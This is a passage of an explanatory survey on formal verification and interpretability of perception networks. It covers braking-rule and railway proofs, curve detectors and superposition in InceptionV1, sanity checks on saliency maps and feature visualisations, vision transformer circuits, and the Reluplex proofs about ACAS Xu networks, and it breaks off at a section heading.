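# Interpretability of deep perception networks and formal bounds on their behaviour: what exists and what is missing

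## Why a proof about a controller does not extend to the network that sees for it

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into an estimate of something in the world, such as the distance to the car ahead or the class of a roadside object. In cars, drones and aircraft, a second program, the controller, acts on these estimates. Engineers have known for decades how to prove properties of controllers. For example, they can prove that a braking rule never lets a vehicle hit a fixed obstacle, provided the rule receives the correct distance. Nobody has a comparable proof for a network that estimates the distance from a picture of an ordinary street.

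Such proofs come from formal verification, which here analyses a loop. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, produces an image of the surroundings. The perception network uses the image to estimate the state, meaning the few quantities that matter for the task, such as position and speed. The controller turns the estimate into a command. The dynamics, which are the physics of the vehicle, determine how the command changes the true state, and the new state leads to the next image. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance already work roughly this way.

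### Specifications, proofs and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system may and may not do. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Mitra and colleagues give the example |cte| ≤ d, where cte (the cross-track error) is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and d depends on the width of the taxiway. For a single program, a specification is usually a pair of conditions. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, require that for every input x that satisfies the precondition, a network's output f(x) satisfies the postcondition. A proof of this covers all the inputs that the precondition admits, including those that a tester checking one input at a time would not have thought to try.

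A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to check. The verifier then returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails.

Verifiers differ in what their answers are worth. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every property one way or the other. A toy network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as a running example is small enough to show the difference by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one of its outputs, y, comes from these steps:

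z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

ReLU(a) is max(0, a), so it keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the specification be y ≤ 4.5. Bound propagation, the quickest method, calculates limits layer by layer. z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 2 + 3 = 5. That limit is correct but too loose, because z₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then z₂ is 0. A verifier that stops here is sound, but it is incomplete because it has to report "unknown" for a true property.

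Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. When x₁ is at least x₂, y simplifies to 4x₁ − 2x₂, which never exceeds 4. When x₁ is smaller, z₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂, which stays below 2. Both cases meet the specification. A verifier is complete if it keeps splitting until it has decided every case, but each ReLU can double the number of cases, so n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

### A braking rule and what happens to its proof

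Take a car that travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking power: 400/10, or 40 m. The rule is "brake when the distance falls to 40 m". Assume that the car starts further away than that, never exceeds 20 m/s and brakes instantly. (A delay of half a second would add 10 m.)

The proof is short. Until the car brakes, the gap is larger than the stopping distance. Once it brakes, the gap and the remaining stopping distance both shrink by one metre for every metre travelled, so the stopping distance never exceeds the gap. At worst the car stops with its bumper at the obstacle, and a sensible designer would add a margin.

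In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that robots which steer and accelerate in two dimensions never hit a stationary obstacle. For moving obstacles, they proved the weaker guarantee that the robot is standing still when any collision happens, since it cannot prevent another vehicle from hitting it while parked. Their proofs leave speed limits and braking power as symbols, so one proof covers every value, and some proofs allow for bounded sensor errors.

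If a network supplies the distance with an error of at most 3 m, the rule can be repaired by braking when the estimate falls to 43 m. When the true distance is 40 m, the estimate is at most 43 m, so the car is already braking. If the estimate is 3 m too low, the car starts to brake at 46 m and stops 6 m short of where it could have stopped.

Only one number in the controller has changed, but the proof now also depends on a different kind of premise, that the network's error is at most 3 m for every image that can occur on any road where the car drives. Suppose the network overestimates the distance by 10 m one wet evening. The car then brakes at a true distance of 33 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 330), about 8.4 m/s or 30 km/h. Every step of the proof is valid, but the premise about the network's error is false.

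*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids having to model the real environment. The braking proof does this, so a car that drives on because its network wrongly reports an empty road still counts as acting correctly.

### What railway proofs assume about their sensors

Older proofs also needed such a premise, because every controller depends on its sensors. The useful comparison is therefore between the assumptions.

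The best-known case is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software in the B method, which refines a logical specification into code step by step, with a proof for each step. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations, the small theorems that make up the proof. Software proved over 90 per cent of them automatically. The team did no unit testing of these components and kept only integration and system tests. Even on railways, formal methods are optional. According to *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (2016), the European standard for railway software highly recommended them for the most critical parts but still allowed a process based entirely on tests.

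Ter Beek and colleagues point out that proved software can still malfunction if the assumptions about its surroundings are wrong. Later projects therefore extended the proofs to whole systems. Sabatier and Burdy (2013) describe one such project, for a New York subway line, in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*. Their team proved that trains under the new control system do not collide, derail on an unlocked switch or exceed their speed limits. The main product was a "book of assumptions" that lists, in plain English, everything that must be true for the proof to hold.

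One part of that proof corresponds closely to the 3 m bound. The on-board computer works out the train's position from tachometers, which count wheel rotations, and from transponders fixed to the track. It then calculates an envelope, a stretch of track that allows for error, and the proof shows that the real train is always inside it. The error bound is therefore proved from smaller assumptions: that each transponder has a unique identity, that the train's database of transponders is correct, and that the wheels never slip in a way the accelerometers miss. Specialists can examine these one by one, and they did. Another assumption was that an axle with brakes but no motor cannot spin faster than the train moves. Writing it down revealed that it was not quite true, since a train braking hard on a slippery rail can violate it. The experts judged such cases unrealistic, and the assumption stayed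 in the book, where anyone can question it.

The Paris system Octys gives an even plainer example. It relies on track circuits, devices that detect whether a train occupies a section of track. Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, assume that a circuit never reads "free" under a train, and note that a circuit that fails reads "occupied", which costs time but not safety. Octys has a backup function that overrides failed circuits, and it slows the reports down. The proof showed how much delay is tolerable:

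Tmax − Tmin ≤ (minimum train length) / (maximum speed)

Tmax is the longest time before the signalling system registers that a train has entered a section, and Tmin is the shortest time before it registers that the train has left. For a 75 m train at 20 m/s, Tmax could exceed Tmin by at most 3.75 seconds. If the difference were larger, the system could lose track of the train between two sections and a switch could unlock ahead of it. The real values met this condition, although the design documents had never stated it.

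Each of these sensors measures one quantity, physics explains how they go wrong, and the track circuit fails safely by reporting the track as occupied. A pedestrian detector has none of these properties. When it misses a pedestrian, it reports an occupied path as free, which is the error the railway engineers rule out.

The research literature also lacks a comparable account of the assumptions about perception. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of physical systems. They start from the premise that a guarantee proved about a model applies to the real system only if the assumptions hold there. Of the labels they attached to the assumptions, 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception, and perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees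 than behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues acknowledge that broader assumptions about the model may include some of the missing ones, but assumptions included only in this way are hard to check.

### Why the network's error bound has no such proof

To prove a bound for the network, as the Flushing team did for the tachometers, we would have to show that |f(x) − d| ≤ 3 for every image x that shows an obstacle at distance d. The function f is known, since every number in it is on file, but it is hard to define which images show an obstacle at distance d.

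A verifier needs "contains a pedestrian" written as a condition on pixels. A 640 by 480 colour image consists of 921,600 numbers, and the condition would have to identify every combination of them that shows a pedestrian, including children, a man in a wheelchair and a woman half hidden by a van, at dusk and in rain. A formula that did this correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers train networks because nobody can write one. Lane markings are no easier to specify. Seshia and colleagues asked in 2016 what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects could be, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with such modules, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

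Some researchers have tried to write the specification in words instead. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) built a language for stating properties in terms of human concepts. They linked the internal representations of an image classifier to those of CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, and checked the properties through that link. This makes it possible to write the specification, but any mistake CLIP makes about a concept carries over into the proof.

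Seshia and colleagues instead propose writing a specification for the whole car and none for the network. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is easy to write down and doesn't refer to pixels. But it is a statement about the world, so verifying it requires a mathematical model of the camera and everything in front of it to determine which images the world produces.

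No exact model of that kind exists for a street. The state in the braking example is a distance and a speed, and those two numbers do not determine an image. The light, the pedestrian's coat and the dirt on the lens all change the pixels while the distance stays at 40 m. Seshia and colleagues argue that in city traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone their possible behaviours. The traditional remedy for an unknown environment is to over-approximate, which means building a model that allows more behaviours than the real environment has. This works well for device drivers. For a camera, the extreme version would allow any array of pixels at any distance. The verifier would soon find some pattern of noise on which the network outputs "200 m" while the obstacle is at 40 m, a counterexample that is valid in the model but irrelevant to real driving.

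Some researchers replace the exact model of the camera with a simplified one. Others use a perception contract, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) explains is an assumed limit on the network's error, tight enough for the rest of the proof to go through. The 3 m bound is a crude perception contract. A verifier that examines only the network cannot confirm this bound, because it relates the network's answer to the true distance, which is not among the network's inputs.

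The size of perception networks is another obstacle. Tran and Xiang (2020) note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete. Every known method that always finds the answer can therefore take exponentially long. The toy network above needed only two cases, and complete proofs exist for small networks with a handful of inputs, but Mitra and colleagues consider most realistic, state-of-the-art perception networks out of reach of such proofs, since these networks can have billions of parameters.

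Network size is probably the least fundamental of these difficulties. By 2020 researchers had applied one verification tool to image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, and better algorithms and faster machines will push the limit further. But even with an infinitely fast verifier, someone would still have to specify what a pedestrian is and which images a street can produce.

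### Why reading the network does not help

An engineer who distrusts the braking rule can read it and see that it compares distance with 40, a number derived from a line of school physics. If someone changes the 40 to 30, the engineer can work out that the car will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

The code of a perception network is readable too, and it is short. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies ReLU and repeats. Nearly the same code serves a network that finds pedestrians and one that sorts photographs of flowers. The two networks differ in their weights, which are numbers set by training and have no names or units. Nobody can look at the four-millionth weight and say what the car would do if that weight were 0.2 instead of 0.3. Tran and Xiang describe such networks as "often incomprehensible to humans" and conclude that traditional verification tools do not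 apply to them.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that a network classifies correctly. Turning a single pixel green makes the network classify the light as green. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but nothing in the program would have led a reader to suspect that pixel.

### Understanding a network and bounding it

Two research programmes respond to this situation, and people often run them together. Interpretability tries to find out how a network computes its answers. Formal bounds establish what a network cannot do on a stated set of inputs. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang also use the word explainability, for accounts of why a network gave one particular answer, and note that many writers treat it as a synonym of interpretability.)

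Formal bounds and explanations of a network's mechanism can each exist without the other. The proof that y ≤ 4.5 in the toy network holds whether y stands for a distance or a price. Conversely, a researcher may discover that certain units inside a classifier respond to wheels and feed a car detector, and may confirm this on thousands of photographs, but still be unable to rule out that some image of a car in fog leaves those units at zero. An explanation describes what normally happens, whereas a bound rules out every exception within the set of inputs it covers and guarantees nothing about inputs outside it.

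Suppose researchers found that the braking car's network estimates distance from the height in the picture at which an obstacle touches the road. An engineer would then know that the estimate is likely to go wrong just before the crest of a hill. A bound proved only for flat roads would not reveal this problem, but the finding would not prove the 3 m limit on any road, even a flat one.

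## InceptionV1 and its successors: what can be read inside a vision network

Researchers have probably spent more time interpreting InceptionV1 than any other vision network. This 2014 network, also called GoogLeNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. With 6.8 million weights, it is small by today's standards.

InceptionV1's units are arranged in layers. Each unit applies one small grid of weights at every position of the image and passes the weighted sum through a ReLU, so it has a separate value, its activation, at each position. A unit "fires" where its activation is above zero. The first layer works on pixels, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before. Training compares only the final category with the label, so no one specifies what each unit should detect.

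Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a network's algorithm from its weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) proposes first finding out what every unit responds to, then working out what the weights between the units do. The units come first because a weight can be interpreted only once both units it connects are understood.

### Drawing what excites a unit

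The main tool for the first step is feature visualisation, which produces an image that makes a chosen unit fire as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. They calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the unit's activation, change all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust them.

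Without further constraints the result is mostly noise, full of fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or scale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes remain. A third is to use a learned model of natural images, which gives the most lifelike pictures but leaves it uncertain which parts came from the unit and which from the model.

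A single picture can also mislead. For one unit, the method produced a picture of the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers added a term that forces several pictures to differ, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The photographs that excite the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

### Curve detectors and the circuit that builds them

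The best-documented units in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in the early layer mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) claims that each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and that together they cover the full range of orientations.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) splits this into claims that could each be false independently of the others. The units must respond to curves themselves and not to something that often appears with them, such as clocks. They must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and have no second function.

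Feature visualisation always produced curves, even with the term that forces variety. To test the unit on photographs, Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, as curve, imperfect curve, curve in an opposing orientation or no curve. When the unit fired strongly, the patch nearly always contained a curve. But the unit fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and patches that produced weak firing were often labelled as having no curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but they found those curves by visualising what had excited the unit, so this evidence is weaker than the blind labels.

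Drawn curves gave a cleaner test, since the researchers could set the radius and angle. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp corners activated it much less, and colour had little effect.

The second step was to explain how the network builds these units. The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each detector in the later layer. If the earlier and later detectors are tuned to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of the full curve. If they are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the sum, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Olah and colleagues don't understand the role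 of many other, smaller weights.

If this account is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it without training. Olah's team did that with a short Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is the most convincing of the tests, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce weights that work. But the match is approximate, and similar responses to drawn curves are little evidence of how the learned units respond to other images.

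The team also edited circuits. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals.

The researchers expected to spend a week on InceptionV1's curve detectors but spent months. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of the units in the early layers. He added that nobody completely understood any non-trivial network.

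### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many of the remaining units don't fit a single description. One unit fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle feature common to all three, since the visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. Such units make circuits hard to read because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

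The network seems to mix features even after it has separated them. One layer contains a car unit that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it lets the network use fewer units.

A small example shows how it can work. Suppose that a layer has two units, which for simplicity may take negative values, and has to store three features. Give each feature a direction, meaning a combination of the two units' values, with 120 degrees between them:

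d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is present, the units hold (1, 0). A later unit detects a feature by taking the dot product of these values with the feature's direction. The result is 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the later layer detects the features correctly. When the first two features occur together, the units hold (1/2, √3/2), and the later layer measures both at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together, and Olah and colleagues state the same condition for cars and dogs.

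A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover such directions from the activations. It approximates the activations x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, measures how strongly feature i is present. There are more directions than units. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty λ times the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so that a few features have to account for each image.

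In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the curve detectors. The ten known units leave gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found curve features that fill several of them. It also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three main parts. Two were ordinary curve features, but the third was again a double curve. Gorton suspected a flaw in the method and raised λ. The double curve faded and the two single curves grew stronger, which fits the suspicion but also means that the list of features depends on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples rather than a systematic count.

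Researchers have since applied the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the feature and watching the network's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each feature by the similarity of the images that activate it. Features that score 0.9 include one that responds to close-ups of a koala and another that responds to hockey. In a user study with 1,000 questions, the scores agreed well with people's judgements of similarity.

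### Saliency maps on a network with random weights

Researchers learned early from saliency maps that the persuasiveness of pictures like these is a problem. A saliency map marks the pixels of one image that supposedly mattered for the network's answer. The simplest map is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score of the chosen class would change if that pixel changed slightly.

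In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A saliency map that reflects what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are randomized. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which works on the last convolutional layer, did degrade. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative contributions at every ReLU, stayed the same even when the whole network was random. For two other methods, the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible, but the signs of the values were unrelated to the original signs.

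A second test used networks that had memorised shuffled labels and so had learned no connection between digits and their names. Guided Backpropagation still marked the strokes of a handwritten zero. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced very similar images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends Guided Backpropagation, arguing that the test's outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and the maps of a random network looked clearly different. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but it also means that passing or failing such a test is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018. Researchers still run the 2018 test routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example,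 applies it to a new transformer and reports that the maps change substantially.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisation had no such check until Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to fool it in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images generated during visualisation, with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The classifier controls a new unit, which passes on the activation of a feather detector for photographs and of a doughnut detector for synthetic images. This switching needs only ReLUs, because adding a large negative number pushes the unwanted signal below zero, where a ReLU outputs zero. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

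When the researchers did this to the whole last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An auditor relying on visualisations would have seen pictures chosen by whoever built the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original, unmodified InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a photograph of a cat, for example, with those caused by the visualisation of the "cat" output. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the visualisation of a cat quite differently from a photograph of one in most of its layers.

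They also proved a limit on the method. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and a perfect visualisation has found the images where it is lowest and highest. Guessing 1/2 for every other image is never wrong by more than 1/2. The theorem is that no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error if all one knows is that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every unit there is another with the same two extremes that behaves differently in between.

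This seems to affect the curve detectors less, because the similarity test covered visualisations of the last layer, far from mixed3b, and the evidence from drawn curves and hand-written weights does not depend on visualisation. The evidence is much weaker for a unit that has been studied only through a visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and combining them with other evidence, as Olah and colleagues had advised.

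### Larger networks are no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have cleaner units, as they might if having more room reduces the need for superposition. It compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet to one with 89 million weights, trained on between one million and 400 million images. Participants saw nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs excites it more. They gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

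With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Synthetic visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried both.

The 80 per cent score also overstates how interpretable the units are, because those trials used the ImageNet photographs that excite each unit most and least. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell close to chance. People could recognise what excites a unit most, but they understood much less about how it responds to other images.

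Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that they assume single units are the right thing to test, which may not hold if networks store features across many units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) largely removes this assumption by testing features from sparse autoencoders. Participants predicted where a feature would fire in a new image and described what it represents. The study covers six vision transformers, two trained on labelled categories and four "foundation models", or large general-purpose networks (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). In 13,400 responses from 377 people, the foundation models were consistently less interpretable than label-trained networks of the same size. A model's interpretability did not correlate with its performance on any of the benchmarks examined.

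### Circuits in vision transformers

Analysing curve detectors by hand took months. For larger networks, researchers now use software to search for circuits. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision transformers. Each component of a transformer adds its result to a running total that later components read. The paper treats each contribution from one component to another as a connection, and a circuit as a subset of these connections.

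To find the circuit for zebras, say, they take 128 photographs of zebras that the network classifies correctly. For each photograph they use a copy from which software has removed the zebra and filled in the background. They then go through the connections one by one and replace what each carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy. If the score for "zebra" hardly falls, they drop that connection from the circuit. The remaining circuit is faithful if

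(accuracy of the whole network) − (accuracy with the circuit alone) ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections reached near-perfect accuracy. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. The accuracy refers to images of the target class, so on its own it doesn't reveal whether a zebra circuit would also label a horse as a zebra. Combined circuits for two classes could, however, tell the classes apart without further training.

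An intervention on CLIP provides better evidence. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word on a picture and the network names the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues located circuits that carry the effect and suppressed their signal. With large lettering, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. With text arranged as a frame, clean accuracy fell further, from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

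Searches on different photographs of one class do not return the same circuit. For two such searches, the number of shared connections divided by the number found in either search was between 0.6 and 0.8. If both circuits are the same size, they share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues see this as a sign that the network has several overlapping ways of doing the same thing. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue instead that existing search methods pick up incidental features of the chosen photographs, and they propose a search with proofs of stability. Both explanations may be partly true, and either way it is risky to speak of "the" circuit for a class.

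### What an engineer can do with a reading

Knowing a circuit helps testers choose which inputs to try. InceptionV1 stores cars partly in its dog units, for example, which is a reason to test it on photographs of a dog in front of a car, which may be rare in a random sample. A tester who has traced a typographic attack can check whether lettering on a van triggers the same connections. Testers can also use a circuit to explain an error after the fact, as with the animals that face right, and sometimes to identify a possible repair.

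But this evidence sets no limit on how units respond to untried images, and Olah and colleagues accept this even for curve detectors, their best case. They write that their seven arguments don't fully exclude a rare second kind of image that makes the units fire. They hold the work to the standards of natural science, where a claim must be refutable but doesn't need a proof.

The curve detectors give a reason for caution, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move their activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues found this by varying only the curve's radius and angle. They call the units "fragile and non-robust" and expect the problem to be worse when all the pixels can vary.

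## ACAS Xu: proofs about a collision-avoidance network with five inputs

Since 2017, researchers have proved properties of networks that are much smaller than InceptionV1 and take five numbers as input instead of an image. The networks belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Sensors and other software work out where the other aircraft is before the networks run, so these are not perception networks. They are still useful here because they have become one of the most popular test problems for verifiers and show how much a proof achieves when the specification is easy to write.

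### Forty-five networks instead of a table

The designers of ACAS Xu computed its turning rules rather than writing them by hand. They modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next, and calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid. The scores form a lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being thinned out by a factor of about 180, the table for horizontal turns exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

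A neural network can approximate the table in far less space. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a set of 45 networks that needs less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Every network receives the same five inputs:

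- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and produces five scores, one per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

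Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between tested points.

### Two properties as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not output "clear of conflict". Its conditions on the inputs are:

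1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

ψ ≥ 3.10

v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

The output condition requires at least one other advisory to have a lower score than "clear of conflict". Formally, "straight ahead" means an angle of at most 3.4 degrees to either side, and "towards" means a heading within 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction.

Property 7 concerns the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a loss of vertical separation 100 seconds away. With that much time left, the network should never advise a strong turn. The property covers the full range of every input:

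0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760

−π ≤ θ ≤ π and −π ≤ ψ ≤ π

100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The output condition is that neither strong left nor strong right has the lowest score.

An engineer can write these conditions because each input, unlike a pixel, is a physical quantity that the property itself mentions.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

To prove property 3, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It adds four inequalities to the input conditions, which require the score of "clear of conflict" to be no higher than any of the other four scores. If no input satisfies all these constraints, the property holds.

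Most of the network fits easily into such a list of constraints, since every layer starts with weighted sums, which are linear equations. The exceptions are the ReLUs. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for the value that goes in and f for the value that comes out, and adds an either-or choice:

either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0

Without these choices, one could solve the problem with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations whose variables have upper and lower limits. It keeps a trial value for every variable, picks a variable whose value breaks a limit, and brings it back to that limit by changing another variable in the same equation. If no other variable in that equation can move in the needed direction, the constraints have no solution.

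Reluplex extends this by letting a ReLU's two variables disagree for a while and repairing them later. Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, where b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and the output is y = f₁ + f₂. Is there an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1? In slightly simplified form, the search runs like this:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still violated |
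|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ = −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is x = 0.5, and the search never had to choose a case for either ReLU.

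The next question is whether y can reach 1.5. Since x is never negative, b₁ is never negative and b₂ is never positive. This fixes both choices, so f₁ equals x, f₂ is 0, and y cannot exceed 1. Reluplex derives limits like these throughout the search, and each one may remove a choice.

Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of the either-or, only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, after Reluplex had split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the limits often settled all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. If any case has a solution, that solution contains an input that breaks the property.

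The algorithm is therefore sound and complete, but only in exact arithmetic. The program used rounded floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

### 2³⁰⁰ patterns and NP-completeness

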